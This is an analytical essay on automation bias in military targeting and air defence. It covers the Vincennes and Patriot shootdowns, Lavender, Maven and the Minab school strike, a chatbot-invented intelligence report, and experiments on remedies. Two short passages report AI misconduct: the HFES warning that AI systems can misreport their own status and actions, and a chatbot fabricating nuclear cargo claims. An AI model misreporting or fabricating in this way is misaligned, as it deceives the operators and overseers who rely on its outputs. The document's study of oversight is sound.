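In their RUSI paper on trust, Balis and O'Neill complained that too many people were still doing military tasks that technology does better and faster. Canter (2026) describes the same problem in Washington in *Automating the Action Officer*. Action officers, the staff who do the Pentagon's daily paperwork, make charts, write papers, give briefings and coordinate with other offices, much as they did in 1956. Canter has done this work at the White House, at the Pentagon and in the intelligence community. His account is one insider's view and includes no measurements, but it helps explain why good software can sit unused in an organisation whose leaders want it.

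Canter divides the work into five stages: a requirement arises, someone assigns it, an officer analyses the problem, the officer produces a paper or briefing, and someone follows up until the matter is closed. Requirements don't always arrive in a form that software can handle. Some arrive in writing every year, while others begin as a remark from a senior official that an officer has to interpret. Canter thinks the technology to automate much of the process already exists, but that agencies lack the shared concepts and guidance to decide which parts to automate.

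The structure of the work also limits what any one officer gains from a tool. If she spends two working days writing a paper and eight waiting for other offices to agree to it, software that halves her writing time saves one day in ten. She must still learn the program, check its draft and answer for its mistakes. It may be reasonable for her to keep writing without the software, even if having every office adopt it together would save the Pentagon a great deal of time.

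Canter warns of three ways to get automation wrong. If an agency automates too little, it congratulates itself while its processes remain outdated. If it automates too much, its staff lose the habit of critical thinking and nobody is clearly accountable. The third danger is automating inconsistently, so that teams that depend on each other work at very different speeds.

When offices adopt AI unevenly, one office's underuse can lead to another's overreliance. Suppose a planning office uses AI to produce four times as many papers, all of which must be reviewed by a legal office that has chosen not to use AI and still reads everything by hand. Unless the lawyers let a backlog build up, they will have to skim, and errors from the planning office's software will get through.

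## What do the air defence accidents show?

Since the 1980s, air defence crews have worked with machines that can choose a target and, in some settings, fire at it without approval. Their accidents show how people use such machines in combat, which surveys and simulations can't. The best-known cases involve the US Navy's Aegis, which protects ships, and the US Army's Patriot, which protects places on land. Both track aircraft and missiles by radar and guide interceptor missiles towards them.

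### The settings and who controls them

The two systems offer almost the same choices, according to Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET):

| Who does what | Aegis | Patriot |
|---|---|---|
| A person decides what each radar track is | Manual identification | Manual identification |
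| Software decides what each track is | Identification "doctrines" | Automatic identification |
| Software picks out threats and a person fires | Auto SM | Semi-automatic engagement |
| Software fires unless a person stops it | Auto-Special | Automatic engagement |

The third setting keeps a human in the loop and the fourth puts one on the loop. In every setting, identification depends on a track's position, speed and electronic emissions, and on IFF (identification friend or foe). IFF equipment sends a signal to an aircraft's transponder and reads the coded reply.

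Who may change the setting also matters. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default, though commanders in the 2003 Iraq war could hold fire by ordering launchers into standby. An Aegis crew can switch on the identification doctrines separately or together, but the CSET study doesn't specify who on a ship may authorise automatic firing, so an outsider can't tell from it whether the captain or a junior officer makes that decision.

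### Seven minutes over the Gulf

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airfield used by both airliners and fighters. The ship's radar detected the airliner 47 nautical miles away. About seven minutes later Captain Rogers decided to fire, and two missiles destroyed the aircraft with some 290 people on board. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) is the main official account. Its investigating team, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the crew's testimony with the ship's data tapes.

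The tapes show an aircraft climbing steadily inside a civilian air corridor and transmitting a civilian transponder code. Early in the flight, an operator picked up a different code, just once, that the ship's intelligence linked to Iranian F-14s. He had aimed his equipment at the airfield, and it didn't follow the airliner automatically, so he may have read the transponder of a military aircraft there. He announced an F-14. One officer suggested it might be a commercial flight, but nobody else in the control room disputed the label.

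The crew had reasons to expect a fighter. Iran had just moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and intelligence had warned of an attack over the 4 July weekend. The airliner had left 27 minutes late and did not answer the ship's warnings, though the standard wording at the time didn't make clear which aircraft the warnings were for.

When the aircraft was about 15 miles away, a petty officer began reporting that it was descending towards the ship. His own readout would have shown it climbing. The officer who advised Captain Rogers on air threats had the same figures on his console, but passed on the report without checking. He testified, "I had no reason to doubt them." Rogers was watching the gunboats on a large screen that couldn't show altitude in real time. He had less than a minute to make the final decision.

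### Did the crew reject the machine?

In their West Point study, Kahn and colleagues describe the *Vincennes* as a case of algorithm aversion. They write that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected the identification. They cite the CSET study, which makes the same claim about Aegis.

The official investigation contradicts them on the central fact. Aegis never identified the aircraft as an airliner, so the crew had no such identification to reject. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of Fogarty's report that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type. The system supplied accurate data on height, speed and course, and the crew had to judge the type of aircraft from that data.

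The crew neglected correct altitude data from the machine. But this doesn't look like algorithm aversion, because the investigators' account doesn't suggest that anyone compared the readout with the petty officer's report and chose the report. The adviser trusted his shipmates and didn't check. Medical officers who examined the case suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which a person who is already sure what is happening unconsciously rejects data that don't fit.

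The crew also relied too heavily on another machine reading, the momentary F-14 code. Because they neglected one reading and over-relied on another, a commander who had decided to trust the equipment more might have prevented the first error but encouraged the second.

Senior officers disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. General George Crist, who led US forces in the region, thought the adviser's last report of a descent may have been pivotal. Crowe thought it was unlikely to have been decisive, because an aircraft nine miles away at 13,000 feet could still have attacked. He argued that even without the F-14 label, the crew would have had to treat an unidentified aircraft as possibly hostile. If he was right, a crew that read every number correctly might still have fired. Both men defended the captain's decision. They were judging their own forces without Iran's flight recorder,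 so their views on blame deserve some caution, but the tapes are good evidence of what the system recorded.

The ship's organisation made the error harder to catch. Rogers had moved his best air defence officer to the seat beside him, which left an inexperienced officer in the post normally responsible for double-checking reports. The screen layout also contributed, and Crowe recommended that the large displays show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

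### Patriot in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot engaged all nine enemy ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and probably destroyed all of them. It also shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three airmen. These figures come from the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary.

In a third incident, a US fighter attacked a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy missile site. Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* adds that the Patriot had been tracking the fighter by mistake.

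In Iraq, Patriot was assigned to stop ballistic missiles, and it could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. It had no assigned role against aircraft. But its software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, and the F-18 was shot down because of a false ballistic missile track. A rule that lets software fire only at missiles protects friendly pilots only if the software identifies missiles correctly.

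The board identified three main shortfalls:

- The IFF equipment performed very poorly, as it already had in many training exercises.
- Air defence systems shared too little information, so a battery could be "very much alone".
- Patriot worked largely automatically, and the Army had trained operators to trust its software.

The third arrangement would have suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq Patriot faced only nine missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The two mistaken shootings amounted to only about one for every 20,000 sorties, but they made up 18 per cent of Patriot's 11 engagements because real targets were so rare.

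### How the Army came to trust the automatic mode

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains where this trust came from. John Hawley is an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for decades and led a study of the 2003 accidents. Patriot's designers took the logic of its automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where tracks are more ambiguous, so the Army's first guidance to crews was not to use the automatic mode.

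That changed with the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used the automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles, which left too little time for a person to handle each step. There were reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but none were shot down. Hawley says the Army became complacent, cut training and staffed its crews with less experienced people. He had warned against relying on the automatic mode in a 1992 paper, and an Army investigator later told him that the paper had predicted everything that went wrong.

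Instructors taught crews to carry out set drills quickly, which prepared them poorly for deciding whether a strange track was real. The board's public summary doesn't give how many seconds the crews had in either shooting, but according to the 2002 guidance, decision time against ballistic missiles was very limited. In 2004 an Army general described the work to Hawley's organisation as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

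Requiring human approval did not prevent every error. In some of the 2003 incidents, according to the CSET study, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the wrong target. Hawley concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automated.

### The safeguard that failed

After the Tornado was lost, commanders wanted another check before Patriot fired. They had units put their launchers on standby while leaving the system in automatic mode. The system could still select a target, but it could not fire until someone made a launcher ready.

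When radar interference produced the false missile track, the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant to prepare for a possible shot, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the nonexistent ballistic missile and found the F-18 instead. Hawley thinks the director either didn't know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure.

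The new practice had added a human step without making clear what that step authorised. The director thought his order only prepared for a decision to fire, but the machine launched a missile in response. An Army board recommended reprimanding him for failing to stop the missile after launch. Hawley considered this unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

The Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, then barred units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence, but ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a battery to request it. Hawley writes that the order effectively took Patriot out of the fight, and it was lucky that no more missiles came. In a few weeks the military had gone from relying on Patriot too much to being barely able to use it.

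### Two services, two balances

In the CSET study, Kahn and colleagues argue that organisations can build automation bias into similar technology, or guard against it, through their own choices:

| | Army with Patriot | Navy with Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| **Doctrine** | Automatic engagement by default | Preference for decisions by people |
| **Training** | Rote drills | Warnings that equipment can fail |
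| **Crew practice** | React quickly and trust the system | Several qualified sailors help identify a track |

The mechanism is plausible because doctrine determines which setting a crew normally uses, and training determines whether a person can do anything useful in that setting. Suppose two crews in semi-automatic mode see the same track labelled "missile". One has practised pressing the button within seconds of seeing the label, while the other has practised comparing the track's speed and height with those of known aircraft. Both have the same formal authority, but only the second crew is likely to catch an error.

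The evidence about the Navy is thinner. The training manual that Kahn and colleagues quote dates from 1991, three years after the *Vincennes* shooting, so it may reflect lessons from the accident and can't show what that crew had learned. It tells sailors that IFF equipment may be faulty and that they should send aircraft to look at a contact. But if there is no time to do so and the contact hasn't replied correctly, they must assume it is an enemy. A crew that followed this advice would be sceptical of its equipment but still quick to fire.

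### How much can a few accidents prove?

Two systems and a handful of accidents can't establish that doctrine caused the difference. Patriot crews were defending against ballistic missiles in 2003, while the *Vincennes* was in a gun battle in 1988. Each service had at least one disaster under its own approach, and nobody has published how often each system's crews handled ambiguous tracks correctly. Without those figures, the accidents can't show which balance was safer.

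The Patriot history is better evidence, because the same service changed its practice over time. Hawley's early warning is also stronger evidence than an explanation devised after the accidents. But crews used the automatic mode in 1991 without shooting down a friendly aircraft, so the mode alone was not enough to cause the accidents. By the time they happened, the Army had also changed the software, the missiles and the training.

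*Machine Failing* (2024) argues instead that flaws in how the military buys and develops software contributed to accidents, including the *Vincennes* and Patriot shootings. In an earlier Patriot failure, the system lost precision after running for a long time. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a fix, but gave it low priority because they didn't expect crews to run the computer that long without restarting it. Closer contact between soldiers and developers might have got the software repaired, which better crew training would not have done.

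This conflicts with Hawley's description of the 2003 shootings as "normal accidents", a term for failures that a complex system makes inevitable. Still, the two explanations overlap. Hawley criticises a development process in which testers find problems too late to redesign the system, and Patriot's automatic mode gave operators few chances to influence a decision. The accidents support the claim that training, doctrine and design together determine whether operators can supervise the system, but they don't show how much each contributed.

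Armed forces also draw one-sided lessons from accidents. After an Iraqi aircraft hit the USS *Stark* in 1987, the United States revised its rules to stress that commanders didn't have to wait for an enemy to shoot first. The following year, the *Vincennes* fired on an airliner. After the Patriot shootings, the rules on firing became more restrictive. A service that responds only to its latest accident may keep alternating between firing too readily and holding fire too long.

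### From written rules to learned systems

The Patriot and Aegis systems in these accidents followed rules that engineers had written. Watching a usually reliable machine is hard because of how human attention works, so it is also hard when the machine learns from data. Hawley reports that the Army later taught crews to question Patriot's classifications, but had barely lengthened their training by 2017. Errors like those of 2003 still occurred in tests, especially when events did not follow the script.

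Accidents involving learned systems may be harder to investigate. Fogarty's team could replay what Aegis recorded second by second, including the buttons its operators pressed. A similar recording of a learned system would show what it recommended, but might not reveal why. Checking the display may also become a less reliable remedy. On the *Vincennes*, checking the right readout would have exposed the false report of a descent. But *The AI Danger In the Making*, from HFES, the professional society for human factors researchers, warns that AI systems can misreport their own status and actions, so the screen could confirm an operator's mistake.

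Hawley's criticism that Patriot was "brittle", meaning unreliable in unusual or ambiguous situations, applies less directly to learned systems. A learned system might handle some ambiguous tracks better than fixed rules do, and fail on others that its training data didn't include. Only tests of the particular system could show which tracks it would handle badly.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that brittleness and opacity are design problems, and that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system enters service. The F-18 case partly supports this, because commanders tried to add a check that the system hadn't been designed for. But the commanders changed how people used Patriot within weeks, with both good and bad effects, so certifying a design can't replace testing the crew's procedures.

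Air defence also differs from the targeting work that armies now give to AI. A crew usually learns soon afterwards that it has shot down an airliner, whereas a headquarters that bombs the wrong building may never find out. The best argument for Patriot's automatic mode was that crews have almost no time to decide whether to fire at a ballistic missile, but decisions to bomb a building are seldom that urgent.

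## What happened when AI was used in Gaza and in the Iran war?

### Lavender

In April 2024, the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine reported that Israeli officers had used a system called Lavender to identify suspected militants in the Gaza war that began in October 2023. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told the magazine that the software scored almost everyone in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. Early in the war, it identified as many as 37,000 suspects.

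The law of war required officers to do everything feasible to verify each target, and the Israeli military says its own directives also require analysts to examine each one independently. But +972's sources said the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists without looking at the intelligence behind them. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, mostly to confirm that the person was a man. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) relays +972's claims that personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" and that the system was wrong up to 10 per cent of the time.

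The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict who is one. It called Lavender a database that helps analysts cross-reference intelligence. The two accounts are partly compatible, because software can cross-reference sources and also turn the result into a score. But they conflict over whether an analyst did any independent work before a strike. Settling that would require records of what analysts looked at and for how long, which outsiders don't have.

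If one name in ten was wrong, a list of 37,000 contained about 3,700 people who should not have been on it. Checking the target's sex would remove some of the women, but not a man who shared a militant's name or had been given the militant's old phone.

The short checks suggest that officers trusted the software too much, but commanders' decisions may have mattered more. Someone has to choose the threshold, the score above which a person counts as a militant. If a high threshold produced 10,000 names, 5 per cent of them wrong, and a low one produced 30,000, 15 per cent of them wrong, lowering the threshold would raise the number of wrong names from 500 to 4,500, even if officers trusted the software no more than before. The threshold also affects how long officers can spend on each name. Twenty officers would need about a year to check 37,000 names at an hour each, but only about ten hours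 at 20 seconds each.

Commanders also decide how many civilians a strike may kill. +972's sources said the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for one junior militant, while the military says it weighs each strike's expected harm individually. If the sources are right, an officer who checked every name perfectly would still have approved many of the strikes that killed civilians. According to Military Times, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, said at the congressional hearing in September 2026 that if commanders decide a certain level of civilian harm is acceptable, the machine is working within limits that people set.

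In the *Black Box Warfare* experiment, Israeli personnel tended to reject a targeting system's recommendations, which gives this reading some support. If soldiers tend to do this when they are free to decide, orders are a more likely explanation for the 20-second approvals than a general faith in machines. But an experiment can't reproduce the pressures of the first weeks of a war, and officers who were ordered to rely on the lists may also have come to trust them.

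### What Maven does

The US military's Maven Smart System, made by Palantir, covers more of the targeting process. According to Defense One, its core functions are generating targets, matching weapons to them and assessing the damage after a strike. It generates targets by cross-referencing public information with closed sources such as the Defense Intelligence Agency's databases, so any errors in those databases carry over into the system.

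The best-known claim for Maven comes from Georgetown's CSET, which reported in 2024 that an Army corps using Maven in exercises had matched the output of the American targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. If each cell had to handle 1,000 targets in a day on 12-hour shifts, the larger one would have 24 hours of staff time for each target and the smaller one about 14 minutes. Much of the difference is probably work that nobody needs to do by hand, such as copying coordinates from one system to another. Some of it is checking, but the comparison doesn't show how much. It also doesn't show whether the 20 people chose their targets as accurately, because it covers only output.

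Evidence on accuracy is scarce. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that early American use of military AI in Somalia reduced harm to civilians. Civilian harm increased when the US introduced the technology, but more strikes or looser rules could also have caused the increase.

The war with Iran, which the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026, was a far larger test. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. The first day's total comes to one target every 86 seconds. Planners had prepared many of the targets beforehand, so this rate doesn't show how long they spent on each, but it roughly indicates how many they needed to have ready at once. Maven supported almost all of the American strikes, and in March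 the Pentagon made it a "program of record", which gives it long-term status, as *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) notes.

Former officials told O'Connor that the software largely did what it was programmed to do and that its users may have been unable to keep up. Feldstein added that commanders use such systems to produce as many targets as possible, and that leaders had mistaken the speed and scale of the strikes for winning. Nine months later, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region. In Goldfarb and Lindsay's terms, Maven had made prediction easy, but nobody had done the harder work of judging what the strikes should achieve.

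### The school in Minab

One of the first day's targets was the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The fullest account, a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), reports that two Tomahawk missiles hit the school and its grounds and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Drop Site News reporters counted at least 156 dead, according to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026), and UN and Iranian officials have given a figure of at least 168.

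Under the rules in force, people made the decision. A target normally passes through intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting officers, lawyers, commanders and launch crews. The head of Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, said during the war that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot. Directive 3000.09 added little because it governs weapons, whereas Maven recommends targets.

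The error began years before the war. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a compound of the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's most powerful military force. By 2017, walls and separate entrances divided it from the compound, and a satellite image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls beside a football pitch. The school also had its own website. In 2019 an American analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main database used in targeting, which continued to list the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

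According to a New York Times report relayed in NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, targeting officials had used a seven-year-old satellite image that didn't show the school. This is hard to reconcile with Bloomberg's chronology, because a seven-year-old image would date from about 2019, when the walls and the pitch were already there. The image may have been older or less clear than reported, in which case the remedy would be newer pictures. Or it may have shown the school without anyone recognising it, in which case officials would need more time to examine the pictures.

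### Did Maven choose the school?

Early reports did not establish whether Maven had nominated the school as a target. The Washington Post found that Maven had suggested and prioritised targets in the war and that the school was on a US target list. But *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI* (Gupta, 2026) reports that a former senior defence official warned the newspaper against assuming that Maven had nominated the school, because the site had probably been on such lists for years.

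Bloomberg later reported that someone fed the site, still wrongly classified, into Maven along with other potential targets, and that it "ultimately emerged" as a recommended target for the first day. This suggests that the site came from the existing records and that Maven helped move it up the list, but it's unclear from this account whether the software or an officer recommended it. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* is right that no published reporting establishes that an AI system decided by itself to attack a school.

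For assigning checks, it may not matter much whether a person or the software nominated the site, because a human planner with the same database would have seen the same label. The software's contribution was speed. According to the Los Angeles Times, staff used to spend hours preparing lists of proposed targets, but before the attack on Iran they did much of that work in minutes through Maven. An officer who spends an afternoon on a list of buildings may happen to look closely at one of them, and a headquarters could lose this informal check without anyone deciding to remove it.

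### Why nobody caught the error

Officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry partly blamed the White House's demand for an overwhelming first assault, which left less time to finalise targets. They also said some Centcom staff relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag out-of-date information or inconsistencies in the intelligence. The officials couldn't say why the staff expected this. Palantir says it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

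If this account is right, the overreliance was an unusual error of omission. The crew of the *Royal Majesty* trusted a navigation system that had broken down, whereas the Centcom staff trusted a check that, as far as anyone has shown, Maven didn't perform. They were reassured when they saw no warning beside the Minab entry, but they had no grounds to be. Better judgment about the software's accuracy wouldn't have helped them. They needed to know what the software did, which a page of instructions could have explained.

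Teams that specialised in preventing civilian harm used to provide a further check. They mapped a target's surroundings, assessed who might be there and suggested less risky ways to strike. Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, reports that the administration ended the programme in 2025. Centcom's team shrank from ten people to one, and nobody from it reviewed the Minab site, partly because the command had decided not to involve the team in planning. Such reviews weren't mandatory, although they had become routine.

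The officials said it was unclear whether a review would have raised doubts about the site. A review would have had a fair chance of doing so, since anyone mapping civilian life around the compound could have found the school's website. But at an hour per target, reviewing 1,000 targets would take ten reviewers two and a half weeks, or one reviewer about six months.

### What the inquiry has and hasn't settled

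A preliminary review had concluded by early March that the United States was probably responsible for the strike. President Trump at first suggested that Iran had done it, and said in July that nobody would ever be able to say what happened. In September a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime. It said the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target and that the failure "went beyond negligence".

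Nearly all the detail about Maven, the staffing and the haste comes from unnamed officials. Some of them worked on the inquiry and had access to the evidence, but they could choose what to disclose, and readers can't check their accounts against the documents. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relayed a CNN report that a related review of the intelligence had been delayed. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, the main report had been nearly complete for months by mid-October, when Pentagon officials planned to hold it until after the 3 November midterm elections at the earliest.

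The House of Representatives' draft defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to a committee within 30 days of completing it. But the Pentagon said publicly in October that the investigation was still under way, and under the bill's wording the 30 days wouldn't begin until the Pentagon said it was finished.

Even a full report on Minab wouldn't show how often such errors happened. Reporters investigated the school, but nobody outside the military has examined most of the other sites, so one known mistake among 1,000 targets doesn't mean an error rate of one in 1,000. At the September hearing, Feldstein asked how far the Pentagon was verifying the accuracy of its thousands of strikes.

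### The changes to Maven

Palantir has since added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, look for anything that should disqualify it and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed. Someone familiar with the work told Bloomberg that these functions had already caught some anomalies. Centcom has tightened its targeting procedures and uses AI more to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. 72news.ru's *Военные США изменили работу ИИ после удара по школе в Иране*, a Russian summary of Bloomberg's reporting, mentions dozens of adjustments to Maven, new public sources of data on where civilians are, and automated checks of what a building is used for. It also says some defence officials and experts privately think the chance of another strike like the one in Minab remains high.

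The new data sources are probably the most useful change, because software that searched public websites and recent images might have found a school at the Minab site. Software that only reread the old database would have found no inconsistency in the Minab entry, since the analyst's 2019 note was not in that database.

The changes also make Maven do roughly what some staff had wrongly believed it already did, which may lead them to rely on it more. Suppose 50 of 1,000 targets are out of date, and reviewers working alone find 30 of them, so 20 get through. If software finds 40 and the reviewers check the rest as carefully as before, they find six more and only four get through. If the reviewers stop checking, ten get through, which is still an improvement. But if the software finds only 25 and the reviewers stop checking, 25 get through, more than without the software. Centcom would have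 to measure how many outdated targets the software and the reviewers each find to know which of these cases applies.

### A false report about a Chinese ship

CNN reported on 18 September 2026 that American forces nearly boarded a Chinese cargo ship during the same war because of something a chatbot had made up. The report relies on four unnamed sources. Many outlets repeated it without independently confirming it, and the commands that reporters contacted did not comment.

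The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* reports that an intelligence analyst asked a chatbot about data on a Chinese ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined classified and public information and wrongly identified the ship's cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst used AI again to format this as a standard intelligence report and sent it up the chain of command. Commanders treated it like any other report. Aircraft were in the air and boarding teams were getting ready when officials looked at the report more closely, found that its contents came from a chatbot, and stopped the operation.

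Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* says that the analyst worked for a special operations command, but that CNN could not find out which tool the analyst used or what the ship was really carrying. The accounts also don't explain what made anyone look again, so it is unclear whether a routine review before the boarding caught the error, which would mean the system worked, though late, or whether it was luck that one officer was suspicious. One source said the report "almost started a war", which is a guess about how China would have reacted.

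Keating calls the incident a textbook case of automation bias. That is plausible, but TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* points out that nobody has said how the report was verified before it reached the people preparing the operation. An analyst may have misread the manifest or never opened it, and those are different mistakes. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, a former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that there had always been bad intelligence officers who didn't question where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it easier for them to be confident and harder to see the source.

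The second use of AI may have done as much harm as the first. An officer reading a claim in a chat window can see that it came from a chatbot, and a cautious one might ask what it was based on. Once software had put the same claim into the usual format, it looked like the work of a trained analyst with sources.

The 2024 guidance on analysis based solely on AI output remained in force until 5 June. If the incident took place in the spring, as its timing within the war suggests, and if the guidance covered this command, the report should have carried a warning. But the analyst has to add that warning, and may see no need to if they don't realise that the chatbot invented the central claim. CNN's sources said that similar errors had happened before and that the military has no common guidelines for catching AI mistakes when it identifies and selects targets.

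### Where the human check stood

Each case had a human in the loop, in the sense that a person had to act before anyone fired a missile or boarded a ship.

| | Where people could check | What went wrong | Likeliest main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lavender** | Between the list and the strike | Officers reportedly approved names in seconds | Command policy, with trust disputed |
| **Minab** | At many points, from the database to the launch | Nobody corrected or questioned an old label | Bad data, then lack of time and misplaced trust |
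| **Chinese ship** | By the analyst, then by officials before the boarding | The analyst missed the error, and the officials caught it | The analyst's trust in the chatbot |

The causes are hard to separate, because command policy led to several of the others. Officers at Centcom were short of time because their leaders wanted 1,000 targets hit in a day, and short of reviewers because the Pentagon had dismissed them. If +972's sources are right, Israeli officers checked names quickly because their army allowed it. The ship case is the only one in which the first mistake seems to have been mainly one person's, and even then the military was urging its staff to use chatbots before it had agreed how to check them.

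Longer reviews would have helped more in some of these cases than in others. With Lavender, they would have removed some wrong names but not changed how many civilian deaths the army would accept. At Minab, an extra hour might have saved the school if an officer had used it to search for the place by name, but not if she had only reread the database.

The officials who stopped the boarding had advantages that Centcom's planners lacked on the first day of the war. They were dealing with one slow-moving ship, and a boarding takes hours to prepare. The false claim about nuclear components was also alarming enough to make someone reread the report. The Minab site was one ordinary entry among a thousand, and it was described as a naval facility when the planners had orders to destroy Iran's navy.

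## Which measures reduce overreliance without causing neglect?

A headquarters could end overreliance by ordering its staff to ignore the software, but they would then lose its correct outputs too. Anyone judging a remedy therefore has to count both how often staff accept wrong outputs and how often they reject correct ones, which many researchers don't do. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 measured overreliance separately and only eight did so for neglect.

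A flight simulator experiment shows why both counts matter. *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, a report for NASA by the psychologist Linda Skitka, describes 80 students who watched gauges and a map while steering a simulated aircraft. Half of them had a program that announced events and told them how to respond. The program failed to announce six events, and students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of those, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Across all 100 events, though, students with the program responded correctly to about 89 and the others to about 84. Removing the program would have prevented most of the omissions but led to more mistakes overall.

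### Training people about machine errors

Skitka tested several remedies in a second experiment, with 144 students. This time the program failed to announce six events and also gave six wrong instructions, such as telling students to respond to a gauge that was normal. The students knew that the program could be wrong and that the gauges never were. They received one of three kinds of training:

| What the students learned | Wrong instructions they followed, out of 6 |
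|---|---|
| They could check the program against the gauges | 3.84 |
| They must check it | 3.31 |
| They must check it, and people tend to make two kinds of error with automation | 2.59 |

Learning about automation bias made students significantly less likely to follow wrong instructions, but being ordered to check did not. Showing half of the students the word "Verify" beside every instruction made no significant difference either. None of the training reduced omissions, perhaps because people have nothing to question when the program gives no instruction. This is a serious limit, since some Centcom staff reportedly took the absence of a warning about the Minab site as reassurance. Skitka counted only overreliance, so the experiment can't show whether the trained students also ignored more of the program's correct instructions.

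Her students heard about machine errors in a briefing. Wilcox and Metcalf want officers to see models fail during training, which might make a stronger impression. Shaw and Nave's third experiment gives some support for this, since payment and immediate feedback seemed to help people follow the AI when it was right and override it when it was wrong. An army could give similar feedback by having officers use its software on old cases and telling them the correct answer after each one.

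The cases should include the software's successes. Failures tend to change people's behaviour more than successes do, so officers who saw only failures might abandon a good tool. Patriot crews had the opposite problem because their drills had taught them to trust the software. Kahn and colleagues conclude from the West Point experiment that overreliance and neglect may need separate remedies.

### Holding people accountable

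A person who expects to justify an answer has a reason to check it. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, found less automation bias in a simulated cockpit among people who felt accountable for their accuracy or performance. But careful people may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check, so feeling accountable may not have caused the difference.

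In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues imposed accountability on some professional pilots and found no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who already felt accountable, however, checked the automation more and made fewer errors. An airline pilot is responsible for her passengers every day, so a reminder from an experimenter may add little. The same could be true of an officer who approves strikes.

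In the most relevant task, from *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 undergraduates identified friends and enemies with software that was right either 60 or 80 per cent of the time. Those with the less reliable software made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among students who were held accountable. A total error count can't show whether accountable students fired on fewer friends by letting more enemies go.

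What superiors hold people accountable for probably matters as much as whether they hold them accountable at all. To discourage neglect as well as overreliance, superiors would have to take it as seriously when an officer dismisses a real launcher that the software found as when she accepts a decoy that it mistook for one.

### Adding a second person

In Skitka's second experiment, published with Mosier and Burdick in 2000, two-person crews missed unannounced events and followed wrong instructions as often as people working alone.

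On average, participants followed 54 per cent of the wrong instructions. If both members of a pair had checked each instruction separately, and either could have stopped the response, the pair would have followed only 29 per cent (0.54 × 0.54). But only the pilot could press the buttons, and the co-pilot had 75 multiplication problems to do as well as watching the screen. People also tend to make less effort when they share responsibility. Skitka cites research in which members of three-person groups made more than twice as many errors at spotting brief flashes as they did alone.

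A second reviewer is more likely to help if she examines the evidence before hearing her colleague's answer and has the authority to object. On the *Vincennes*, the adviser who passed on the report that the aircraft was descending had its correct altitude on his own console. *Addressing the Challenges in NextGen Decision Making* (Mosier, Fischer and Orasanu, 2012) recommends that flight crews monitor and challenge their automation, as they already learn to do with one another.

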